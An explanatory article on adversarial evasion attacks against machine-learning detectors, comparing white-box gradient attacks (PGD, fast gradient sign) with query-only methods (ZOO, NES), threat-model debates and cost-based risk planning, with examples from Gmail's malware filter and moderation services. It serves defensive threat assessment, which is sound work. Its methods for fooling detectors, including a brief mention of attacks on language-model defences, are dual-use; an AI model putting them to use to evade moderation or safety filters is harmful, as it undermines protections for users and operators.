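# Black-Box and White-Box Adversarial Attacks: Why Attacks That Need Only Forward Passes Matter for Threat Assessment

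## What an attacker can see and what an attacker can compute

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning system is a deliberate change to an input that makes the system give a wrong answer. Many of the systems that people attack in this way are detectors: programs that take a file, an e-mail, a photograph or a text and give it a score or a verdict such as "malicious", "phishing" or "AI-generated". An attacker who alters an input at the time of use, so that the detector misses it, is carrying out an evasion attack. (Attackers can also tamper with the data on which a model trains. That is poisoning, a separate subject.)

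Writers on evasion usually sort attacks into two groups. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute anything from them. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks them and relies on the target's outputs, on other models, or on both. The best-known attacks use the model's gradient, which an outsider cannot compute directly. Keeping the model secret does not block every attack, though, because some need only forward passes, which means they run the detector and read its output without computing a gradient. How well secrecy protects a detector depends on what the attacker can see and what can be computed from it.

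### Scores, thresholds and budgets

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, treat a detector as a function $g$ that gives every input $x$ a number. If $g(x)$ is below zero the verdict is "legitimate", otherwise "malicious". Zero is only a convention, and many detectors rescale the number to lie between 0 and 1 and put the threshold at 0.5 or wherever the operator likes. The attacker starts from a malicious input $x^0$ and looks for a nearby input with a low score:

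$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the altered input is from the original, and $d_{\max}$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. A score just under the threshold would be enough, but Biggio and colleagues have their attacker push the score as low as possible, because a defender can catch a borderline input by moving the threshold slightly.

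For images, the budget is usually a bound on the change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 means no colour value may change by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which keeps the altered picture close to the original for a human viewer. Software doesn't have to look the same to a person. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, a study of Gmail's malware filter, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) point out that a file with 1,000 altered bytes is still malware if it does its malicious work, and is not obviously more suspicious than a file with 10. They count altered bytes anyway, since a small count shows how fragile a model is and lets them compare defences. Their attacker's real constraint is the file format, because the altered file has to open and run. A norm bound is therefore a decent approximation of the attacker's true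 constraint for a photograph that must look the same, but a rather poor one for a program.

### The forward pass, the backward pass and the gradient

A forward pass is one run of the detector on an input. The gradient lists the rates at which the output changes with each part of the input. For an image, it might have one number per pixel, positive if raising that pixel's value raises the score and negative if it lowers the score. Software normally computes the gradient with a backward pass through the model (backpropagation), which applies the chain rule of calculus from the output back to the input and yields all the rates at once, however many parts the input has.

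The backward pass needs the model's internals, and a small network makes it plain why. For a network with one layer of hidden units and S-shaped activation functions, Biggio and colleagues give the rate for input $i$ as

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = g(x)\,(1 - g(x)) \sum_k w_k\, \delta_k(x)\,(1 - \delta_k(x))\, v_{ki}$$

where $v_{ki}$ is the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $k$, $\delta_k(x)$ is that unit's activation, and $w_k$ is its weight in the final score. An outsider with access to the scores can read off $g(x)$. Everything under the summation sign is inside the model.

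The standard way to turn gradients into an attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this form of it:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

$x^t$ is the altered input after $t$ steps and $x$ is the original. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct label $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel moves by the same amount, the step size $\alpha$, in whichever direction raises the loss. $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi_{x+S}$ projects the result back into the budget by pulling in any pixel that has strayed too far from its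 original value. (The method is "descent" on the negative of the loss, hence the plus sign.)

When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the runs ended at different perturbations but very similar losses. They conjectured that no attacker who uses only gradients would do much better than PGD. They call this kind of attacker "first-order", and an attacker who can only evaluate the model on chosen inputs "zero order".

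A logistic detector with three inputs is small enough to attack by hand. Let its weights be $(2, -1, 0.5)$, with no bias. The detector adds up the weighted inputs to get the logit, $z$, and turns it into a score with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A score of 0.5 or more means "malicious".

A forward pass on the input $(1, 0, 1)$ gives a logit of $2 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 0 + 0.5 \cdot 1 = 2.5$ and a score of 0.92, so the detector flags the input. With the usual logarithmic loss, the gradient for the label "malicious" is $-(1 - 0.92)$ times the weights, or about $(-0.15, 0.08, -0.04)$. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, which are the reverse of the signs of the weights. One step of size 1 therefore lowers the first input, raises the second and lowers the third, which gives $(0, 1, 0)$. The new logit is $-1.0$ and the new score is 0.27, well under the threshold. The logit has fallen by 3.5, the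 sum of the absolute values of the weights, which is the most that any change of at most 1 per input can lower it.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this single signed step as the fast gradient sign method and noted that it is exact for logistic models but approximate for deeper networks. They tested it on a logistic model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by up to 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%.

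Budgets for photographs are much smaller than that, and a budget of 8/255 would lower the three-input detector's logit by only 0.11. But the drop grows with the number of inputs, because the change to each input lowers the logit a little more. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a linear detector's weights average only 0.00074 in size, a budget of 8/255 is enough to lower its logit by the same 3.5.

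Blind guessing does badly by comparison, because only one of the eight ways to move all three inputs of the small detector by a full step brings the score below 0.5. With many inputs, the pushes from random noise mostly cancel out, as Goodfellow and colleagues observed. An attacker who can read the score can instead change one input at a time, see whether the score rises or falls, and recover the small detector's three signs in three extra forward passes.

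### Levels of access

The most generous level of access is to a model's full internals, and even people outside the company that built the detector can have it, as happened with part of Gmail's malware filter. The filter first looks for known signatures, then routes each attachment to a scanner specialised for its file type, such as PDFs or Windows programs. One of the routers is Magika, a neural network that estimates a file's type from 1,536 bytes taken from its start, middle and end. Google had released Magika as open source, and when Nasr and colleagues studied it, Gmail was running the same parameters Google had published. They could therefore compute gradients on their own machines. By changing 13 bytes without breaking the file, they made Magika mistake the file's type in 90% of cases, so that a PDF, for example, could go to a scanner not built for PDFs.

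The attackers had full access to the internals of the router only. They could not inspect the signature matching, the other routing rules or the scanners, but they could observe whether a message was blocked or delivered to a second account of their own. To get a malicious PDF through, they also had to remove its file extension, since Gmail seemed to send anything ending in .pdf straight to the PDF scanner. A statement of access should therefore name the component it covers. Calling this white-box access to Gmail's malware filter would have been false, and calling it black-box access would have missed the weakness.

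An attacker with partial knowledge of a model has grey-box access. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), gives the example of an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. Attackers targeting Gmail are now in this position, because Google responded to the study by deploying a hardened version of Magika whose parameters are not public, but the original architecture and training code still are. Such an attacker can attempt a transfer attack by training a surrogate model, using gradients to attack it, and submitting the result to the real target.

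Usage of these labels varies. Nasr and colleagues call that last attacker "black-box". NIST reserves "white-box" for someone who also knows the training data, so an attacker with every parameter of Magika and none of its training files would count as grey-box, even though knowing the training data would not change the gradient. Brunner (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, mentions a proposal to rename the whole black-box setting "gray-box" because attackers nearly always know something, and reports that it never caught on. Brunner takes the practical approach of calling the setting white-box if the attacker knows the architecture and parameters, and black-box if not.

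For attackers on the outside, the most careful sorting comes from Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (the title is short for "systematization of knowledge"), who reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. They classify each attack by four things:

- query access: whether the attacker can submit inputs to the target and learn from the response before making the final attempt;
- feedback: whether a response contains only the predicted label, scores for the top few labels, or scores for all of them;
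- quality of the attacker's own data: whether it has no overlap, some overlap or complete overlap with the kind of data on which the target was trained;
- quantity of that data: whether there is enough to train a useful model.

The next three levels of access differ in the feedback the attacker receives. With full scores, the attacker gets a number for every category, and attacks that use these numbers are called score-based. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a deployed example, a free service that checks text and images for harmful content. It returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each of 13 categories, such as harassment and graphic violence.

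With top-k scores, the attacker gets numbers only for the highest-ranking labels. Google's Cloud Vision service, which labels the contents of images, returns 10 results by default, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1, according to Google Cloud's documentation. The attacker can't see the rest of the very long list of possible labels. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked this service in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* and report that its scores do not sum to one across the labels, so an attacker cannot treat them as ordinary probabilities.

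At the next level down, the attacker sees only the final decision. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of Google Photos, which labels a user's pictures without showing any scores. Someone who emails attachments to their own account and checks whether they arrive has the same kind of access to Gmail's filter as a whole. Attacks at this level are called decision-based, or hard-label.

At the lowest level of access, the attacker cannot query the target at all and makes only one submission, the real one. Many students are in this position with Turnitin's detector of AI-written text. *How to Use and Interpret Turnitin AI Writing Detection*, a guide from the University of Wisconsin-Superior, states that instructors and administrators can see the score but students cannot. The attacker can still practise on other detectors, and the two data categories of Suya and colleagues matter most here because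 success depends on how closely the practice model resembles the real one.

These levels do not form one strict ranking of danger. An attacker who knows the architecture but can never submit a query is not clearly better off than one who knows nothing about the model but can query it freely and read the scores. Access to data also varies independently of the levels, since an attacker with no query access may hold a large collection of exactly the right files. Published attack performance does not always follow the order either. Suya and colleagues found only one earlier attack designed for top-k scores. They built a better one, but a decision-based attack, which uses less information, still beat it for most of the test. An attacker who receives top-k scores can ignore them and use only the verdict, so top-k access cannot be worse for the attacker than the verdict alone. The result reflects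 where researchers have put their effort, and defenders should not take it as a sign that showing a few scores is harmless.

### Two questions behind "black-box" and "white-box"

The usual vocabulary also conflates whether the attacker knows the model with whether the pipeline (everything between the submitted input and the final verdict, including ordinary code) has a useful gradient that someone with complete knowledge could compute. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on language models, includes the ability to compute gradients in its definition of white-box access. That definition is reasonable for a single neural network, but it does not fit detectors in general.

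Suppose the designer of the three-input detector adds a line of code that rounds each input to the nearest whole number before applying the weights. The attacker still knows the weights, $(2, -1, 0.5)$, and changing $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(0, 1, 0)$ still evades the detector. But a tiny change to an input now leaves the score unchanged, except at the points where the rounding jumps, so the gradient of the whole pipeline is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The same is true of a decision tree, which checks whether values are above thresholds such as 0.5, and of any final verdict that comes from comparing a score with a threshold.

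| | The pipeline has a useful gradient | The pipeline has no useful gradient |
|---|---|---|
| **The attacker knows the model** | Compute the gradient and run PGD or a relative of it. Example: Magika while Gmail ran the published parameters. | Run the pipeline privately and search with forward passes, or try a smooth approximation. Example: a company testing its own filter of decision trees and rules. |
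| **The attacker does not know the model** | The gradient exists but is out of reach. Estimate it from scores, search by queries, or borrow the gradient of a surrogate. Example: a neural image classifier behind a paid interface. | Search by queries, or try a transfer attack. Example: a mail filter that combines signatures, routing rules and several scanners. |

People usually take "white-box attack" to mean the top left cell and "black-box attack" to mean the bottom row. Discussion tends to overlook the top right cell, which contains attackers who have every advantage an insider can have except a gradient. They can use the same forward-pass-only attacks as outsiders, but on their own machines nobody counts their queries or suspends their account, and they can often read intermediate scores that the finished product hides. However, Suya and colleagues observe that attacks that estimate a gradient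 from the outputs make little sense against a model that has none, whereas gradient-free search still applies.

How much the gradient helps an attacker varies. Language models have a gradient, but their input consists of discrete words, and a small change of wording can change the output greatly in a way the gradient did not predict. *The Attacker Moves Second* calls current gradient attacks on these models unreliable even with full access, and generally recommends methods that search over text directly. Against one defence in the paper, though, a gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for a search by reinforcement learning. File bytes are also discrete, but the gradient helped considerably in the attack on Magika. This standard white-box attack used the gradient to pick promising bytes to change, then ran the model forward on each candidate and kept the one with the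 lowest loss.

A decision-based attack, one of the methods in the right-hand column, needs only the target system's final decision. In a thesis, Brunner was therefore able to use the same attack to compare neural networks with older computer-vision pipelines, for which white-box attacks are hard to design, and found that both were vulnerable. Brunner also used the attack to produce working adversarial images for commercial image services from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Clarifai.

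## Three views of which attacker to plan for

A company that runs a detector can't test it against every attacker at every level of access, so it has to choose a threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge, capabilities and resources. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that a security claim without a threat model is hardly worth checking. Either no experiment could contradict it, or a trivial one would, because an attacker with no limits always succeeds.

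Researchers disagree about how much knowledge and access a threat model should give the attacker. Some assume that the attacker knows everything about the detector. Others prefer to test the deployed system through its inputs and outputs, as an outsider has to. A third view, popular in industry, starts with the attacker's goal and the resources needed for each way of reaching it. Some researchers have argued for more than one view. Anish Athalye, for example, co-wrote influential papers supporting the first and the second.

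### Assume the attacker knows everything

The first view comes from cryptography. Kerckhoffs's principle, which Carlini and colleagues trace to a text of 1883, is that a security mechanism should hold up even when the adversary knows exactly how it works. Cryptographers publish encryption algorithms and keep only the keys secret. Relying on the design staying secret is called "security through obscurity".

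The principle treats keys and designs differently because a leaked key is easier to replace. A user can generate a new key in moments, and the old one is then useless for later messages. Replacing a design takes much longer, and if its security depended on secrecy, a leak exposes every user of the system at once. Attackers can also share the design with each other, and the defender may not find out.

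Carlini and colleagues turn this into two tests for anything a defender wants to keep secret. The secret must be easy to replace, and an attacker who can query the system must not be able to extract it. A detector's random numbers pass both tests if it draws new ones for each input. If the designer instead adds the same random vector to every output, the secret fails, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the output they expected.

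A detector's parameters are hard to replace and can be extracted through queries. Replacing them means training, testing and deploying a new model. To extract them from the three-input detector with weights $(2, -1, 0.5)$ and no bias, an attacker can submit $(0,0,0)$, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, which return scores of about 0.50, 0.88, 0.27 and 0.62. Inverting $\sigma$ turns these scores into logits of 0, 2, −1 and 0.5, which are the bias and the three weights. Four queries won't reveal all the parameters of a large neural network, but each response still gives the attacker some information about them.

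Even within this view, papers disagree about how much access the attacker should have. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, say the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to submit queries, which allows a defender to keep the parameters private. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends testing against full knowledge, parameters included. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposes an additional "translucent-box" attacker, who knows the training process but not the trained model, and considers this consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle. On that reading, the parameters are something like the key. The paper still calls a defence that survives white-box attacks the ultimate objective.

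All of them agree that the attacker should know which defence is in place. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner described an attacker who is unaware of the defence, but only to show that some defences failed even against an attacker that weak. Other researchers then used the definition to justify testing against no stronger attacker. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, object that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place and try to get around it. They add that even a black-box attacker may know the defence and lack only its exact parameters. Carlini and colleagues asked researchers to stop citing the 2017 paper to justify assuming an unaware attacker.

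The case for worst-case testing also has a mathematical side. Let $a$ be any attack that keeps its changes within the budget $d_{\max}$. Then, for a model $f$ and an input $x$ with correct label $y$,

$$L(f(a(x)), y) \;\le\; \max_{x' :\, d(x', x) \le d_{\max}} L(f(x'), y)$$

The right-hand side depends on the model, the input and the budget, not on how the attacker finds $x'$. The maximum therefore covers attackers who use gradients, queries or a surrogate model, and a defender who can show that it is low has a guarantee that also holds against attacks not yet invented. Testing only against a weak attacker measures the left-hand side for one particular $a$, and a better attack may exceed that value. For the same reason, robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the other way round.

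Random testing is a poor substitute for testing against an attacker. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the difference, but an attacker searches for the failure.

The maximum loss is usually intractable to compute for a neural network, so researchers run the strongest attacks they can devise and see how high the loss goes. A failed attack is evidence, but not proof, that the maximum is low. The first view therefore emphasises adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the particular defence. Athalye and colleagues, who broke most of a batch of newly published defences, stress that a defender must show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one.

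The guarantee also covers only perturbations within the budget. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm bounds don't match real threats well, but argue that a model that fails under small perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. The small-perturbation test is therefore useful for rejecting defences, but much less useful for approving a malware detector, because its attackers don't have to keep their changes small.

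Holders of this view don't want to limit the attacker's computing power either. Athalye and colleagues say that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues repeated the argument for defences of language models. They accept that a defence can rest on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but not if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break it in 24 hours.

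A common objection is that attackers with complete knowledge of a defence hardly exist. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, argues that when a defence is not publicly known, only a well-placed insider could supply complete knowledge of it, including its threshold. If so, a fair test would also account for the company's means of catching insiders. This objection is reasonable for a filter whose operator publishes nothing, but it does not apply to Gmail's file-type router, because anyone could download for free what an insider would know.

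### Judge the deployed system from the outside

Most people who might attack a commercial detector see only a web form or a programming interface. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) compares this interface to a cryptographic oracle, which answers any query without revealing how it works. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had already designed transfer attacks for this setting. Ilyas and colleagues instead use the target's own outputs. They argue that even the usual black-box setting, with unlimited queries and a probability for every category, gives attackers more than many real services do, since those services may charge for queries or return less information.

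This setting appeals to researchers partly because an attack that works in it is more alarming. An attack that needs the model's parameters threatens a company only once somebody has obtained them, whereas any customer could carry out an attack that works through the public interface. An attack is therefore a stronger result when it needs less access, while a defence is a stronger result when it withstands an attacker who has more. This largely explains how Athalye could co-write one paper that argues for assuming the attacker has full knowledge of the model and another in which the attacker has almost none.

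The other argument for testing from outside is that it can cover the whole system. A deployed detector is a pipeline, and a white-box test of one model may reveal little about the rest. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, describe an attack by Xiao and colleagues on the step that resizes pictures before an object-recognition model receives them. The resizing turned the original into a picture of something else, which the model then labelled correctly.

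For example, suppose a pipeline shrinks each picture by keeping only every fourth pixel in each direction. An attacker who changes only those pixels, one in sixteen, controls the model's entire input. Testing the model alone would not reveal this, however much the tester knew about its parameters. Such tests can also make the model look weaker in the laboratory than it is in use, because a pipeline that compresses or rounds its inputs may remove small perturbations that would have fooled the model.

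A test through the interface exercises every component, including those unknown to the tester, but it may not reveal which one failed. In an example from Apruzzese and colleagues, researchers found that changing certain characters made Google Translate mistranslate text, but outsiders could not tell whether the preprocessing or the model was at fault. A test that finds no failure is also hard to interpret, because a cleverer attacker might have succeeded with the same access.

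Someone who holds the first view can answer that the pipeline's operator can give its testers all the code and parameters and let them run the whole pipeline privately. The realism argument is a strong objection to testing one part and reporting on the whole, but it gives an operator with full access no reason to test with less.

People who favour testing from outside also disagree about what the attacker gets to see. Designers of score-based attacks can point to real services that return scores, such as OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Cloud Vision. Ilyas and colleagues say that deployed systems often hide the score, and they built an attack that needs only labels. Apruzzese and colleagues go further and describe "invisible" systems, whose ordinary users may not learn whether, when or why the detector acted. If a post disappears after two days, its author cannot easily tell whether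 the image model, a rule about new accounts or a human moderator caught it.

Probably no single assumption about the attacker's feedback is realistic, because the feedback depends on the service and the operator can change it. Researchers could at least state which kind of feedback they assume, using the list from Suya and colleagues, but Apruzzese and colleagues found that most papers on query attacks said only that the output was "a probability".

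Even black-box attacks may work less well in practice than published results suggest. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, note that recent studies report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, and argue that several common mistakes inflate such results. They attacked commercial cloud services directly instead of models on a local machine, and found the attacks less effective there. Some of the research that supports the second view therefore falls short of that view's own standard of realism.

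*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compares the six most studied kinds of attack with how 271 industrial practitioners use AI. It reports that research is often too generous to the attacker, assuming information that is rarely available in practice. But it also reports that each of the threat models applies to some real use, which is a reason not to dismiss the well-informed attacker.

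### Plan by the attacker's costs and aims

Knowing an attacker's capabilities isn't enough to predict which attacks they will use. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese and five colleagues at universities and companies including Meta, approaches the question through economics. Any attacker with enough resources will eventually succeed, so the purpose of a defence is to increase the resources an attack requires, and the defence takes resources too. An attacker who can get a phishing page past the detector by blurring a logo, a trick the team found on real pages, has no reason to compute a gradient.

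An argument on Twitter in July 2022 shows how far apart the two sides can be. Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the AI group at the security company Sophos, had explained why adversarial examples were not the group's first priority. Konstantin Berlin, the group's head, added that cybercrime is a business, and that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no common feature for a defender to block, not optimising an adversarial example. Berlin bet that if someone used most of the published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within a few hours and the attacker would have to rewrite the tool.

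Battista Biggio replied that a black-box search over realistic changes to a file could still find blind spots in complex systems, and that researchers had never set out to bypass a real antivirus pipeline. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the two sides were working with different threat models. Sophos was thinking of bulk attacks, while researchers tend to assume a subtle attacker. Berlin's bet is plausible for bulk attacks, but it offers little reassurance to a company that fears one carefully prepared file aimed at one valuable customer.

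The attacker's aim matters as much as the cost. A spammer wants people to see the spam, and fooling a model is only one way to achieve that. Some inputs never reach a model, because network intrusion detectors often route traffic that matches a known signature elsewhere. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want a threat model to state what the attacker knows about each component and can do to it. They would replace the terms "black-box" and "white-box" with perfect, limited or zero knowledge of a named component.

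"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" proposes that the defender first compare the attacker's likely gain with the cost of the attack, to get a rough likelihood. The defender then combines that likelihood with the potential damage to estimate the risk, and weighs the risk against the cost of building and maintaining a countermeasure. The attacker's costs should include human time and expertise, which a count of queries leaves out. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that the paper reviews from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 27% did not mention costs at all.

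This approach gives value to defences that a strict reading of Kerckhoffs's principle would reject. If most attackers know little about the system, a defence that stops only them is still worth having. One reviewer of the paper asked its writers to separate defences that hold up against attackers who can only submit queries from defences that work only because attackers don't know what the defender is doing. The reviewer thought only the first kind was reasonable. Apruzzese and colleagues accepted the distinction and agreed that a defence against attackers with perfect knowledge would be better, but they objected to rejecting a paper merely because its attacker has imperfect knowledge, if that attacker is likely.

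In *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) apply the cost argument to the company. Training a robust model, one that an attacker cannot easily fool, can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model, and the robust model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. They ask how many more mistakes a company should accept.

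Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy that the company gives up by switching to the robust model. An ordinary mistake costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on anything else. The two models then have the same expected cost per input when

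$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p \;=\; \big(c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p\big)(1-A+z)$$

If both kinds of mistake cost the same, this reduces to $z = pA$. With a 95% accurate model and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, even before counting the cost of training it. This calculation also overstates the robust model's value, because real robust models still fail against some attacks.

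The result is sensitive to the cost of an attack, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. A customer who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, whereas a fraudster moves the money out of reach. Writing $k$ for $c_a/c_n$ and solving the same equation gives

$$z = \frac{kpA}{1 - p + kp}$$

With $k = 10$ and the other numbers unchanged, the robust model breaks even at about 86.3% accuracy, which is much easier to reach. A high rate of attack has a similar effect. If a fifth of the files that reach a malware detector were evasion attempts, the robust model could be 19 percentage points less accurate and still break even, even with equal costs. "Most applications" in their argument includes many models that nobody has a motive to fool, whereas detectors of malware, phishing and fraud are built to deal with adversaries.

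Raff and colleagues rate white-box evasion as impractical for an average company, but evasion with partial knowledge or through an interface as realistic. These ratings are their judgement, not measurements. They would often deal with the risk by means other than robust models, such as requiring a credit card to sign up, adding hand-written rules, or retraining every few months so that old attacks stop working. Carefully checking a random sample of predictions would help a company estimate $p$. They find robust models most useful when a security breach has already exposed the model or its data, and when the company ships the model to users who can take it apart, as antivirus companies do.

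The weak point of any cost argument is that $p$ can change. Attackers choose their methods partly in response to defences, and once somebody packages a difficult attack as an easy tool, others can use it with less effort. An attack may be rare this year only because simpler ones still work. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their evidence at a 2023 conference, where they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

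Attackers without gradients may still attack the model, but studies disagree about how much danger they pose. In their study of Gmail's filter, Nasr and colleagues argue that such an attacker could run much the same search by picking candidate changes at random and keeping the best. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detectors, argues that the most practical attacks on those systems are blind changes that need neither knowledge of the model nor queries, and that most defences against gradient attacks take a lot of resources for little benefit.

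### Where the views part

On principle, the three views are closer than their slogans suggest. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may properly study attackers with perfect knowledge. Carlini and colleagues, for their part, say that testing a spam detector against an adversary without direct access to the model should look very different from measuring the worst case for a self-driving car's vision system. Much of what remains in dispute turns on five questions of fact:

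1. How much success, time and money does an attacker lose by having only forward passes and no gradient?
2. Does a pipeline that cannot be differentiated resist attack, or does it stop only the attacks that need a gradient?
3. Do the models inside deployed detectors stay hidden from the people who want to evade them?
4. Can a defender limit an attacker's queries, or notice them in time to act?
5. What methods have attackers of deployed detectors actually used?

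## What an attacker loses without the gradient

An attacker who can only run forward passes can still estimate the gradient, or search without it, but has to run the detector many more times than one who has the gradient. The attacker may also have to accept a larger change to the input or a lower chance of success.

An attacker who has the model's internals can compute the gradient with a forward pass and a backward pass. The backward pass usually takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Computing how the loss changes with each of the 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, say people train networks with gradients because the gradient of the loss takes about as much computation as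 the loss itself.

### Measuring one input at a time

Anyone who can read a detector's score can measure its gradient by changing the inputs one by one. The usual formula is the central difference,

$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

where $f$ is the score or a loss calculated from it, $h$ is a small step and $e_i$ is a change to input $i$ alone. Each input takes two queries. A one-sided difference compares every changed input with the same starting point, so it takes only one query per input plus one for the starting point, but it is less accurate when the score curves.

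The four queries that recovered the three-input detector's weights earlier gave one-sided differences with a step of 1. Smaller steps follow a curved score more closely, but they also produce smaller changes in it. Raising each input in turn by 0.1 from the flagged input $(1, 0, 1)$ changes the logit by only 0.2, −0.1 and 0.05.

Rounding can hide such small changes. If a service rounds its scores to two decimals, the scores for the starting point and the three altered inputs are 0.92, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.93, so the effect of changing the second input disappears. The attacker can recover it by taking larger steps. Raising each input by 1 in turn gives 0.99, 0.82 and 0.95, which show all three signs.

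For the 224 by 224 image, one gradient takes 150,529 queries with one-sided differences and 301,056 with central differences. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated 536,406 queries with central differences for Inception-v3, an image classifier with 299 by 299 pixel inputs. They say a single run of that network takes tens of milliseconds on a GPU. At 20 milliseconds a run, one gradient would take about three hours, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

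But attackers rarely need the full gradient. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, neighbouring pixels often have similar effects, and attackers can stop as soon as the score crosses the threshold.

In ZOO (zeroth order optimization), the attacker picks one pixel value at random, uses two queries to measure how changing it affects the attack's loss, adjusts it and picks another. Chen and colleagues processed 128 values at a time to use the GPU efficiently. They also designed the perturbation at 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to fit the image, which left 3,072 numbers to choose instead of 268,203. When progress stalled, they moved to 64 by 64 pixels and concentrated on the regions where earlier changes had been largest, usually around the main object.

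The choice of loss matters too. A well-trained classifier often gives one label nearly all the probability, so a small input change that helps the attack barely affects the scores. Chen and colleagues therefore used the difference between the log-probabilities of the correct label and its closest rival, which makes such changes easier to see.

ZOO was about as effective as the white-box attack of Carlini and Wagner, one of the strongest at the time, but took longer. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that pixel-by-pixel methods need millions of queries for a targeted attack on a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label, not just any wrong label as in an untargeted attack, so the two are the same for a detector with only two labels.

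### Measuring along random directions

In 2018 Ilyas and colleagues reduced this cost by changing all the pixels at once. They adapted natural evolution strategies, or NES, a family of optimisation methods that work without derivatives. The attacker draws a random direction $u$, with an independent, normally distributed number for each pixel value. The attacker then queries the image twice, once with a small multiple of $u$ added and once with it subtracted. After $n$ such pairs, the estimate of the gradient is

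$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2ns}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x + s u_i) - f(x - s u_i)\big)\,u_i$$

where $s$ sets the size of the change. Directions that alter the score a lot get a large weight in the sum, and directions that make no difference drop out. The attacker then takes a PGD step with the signs of $\hat g$ and starts again.

Pairing each random direction with its opposite removes much of the noise from the gradient estimate. Both scores in a pair include the original image's score, say 0.92, and subtracting one from the other cancels it. Without the subtraction, every random direction would enter the sum with a weight of about 0.92, whether it was useful or not.

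The estimate is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. If the score changes in a straight line over the distance $s$, then for an input with $D$ values the expected squared error is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g - g \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2} = \frac{D + 1}{n}$$

The error therefore grows with the number of inputs and shrinks with the number of pairs. With 50 pairs and 150,528 inputs, the error is typically 55 times as long as the gradient itself. Ilyas and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't depend on the number of inputs, but it concerns the length of the gradient's projection onto the random directions and doesn't guarantee that the estimate points the right way.

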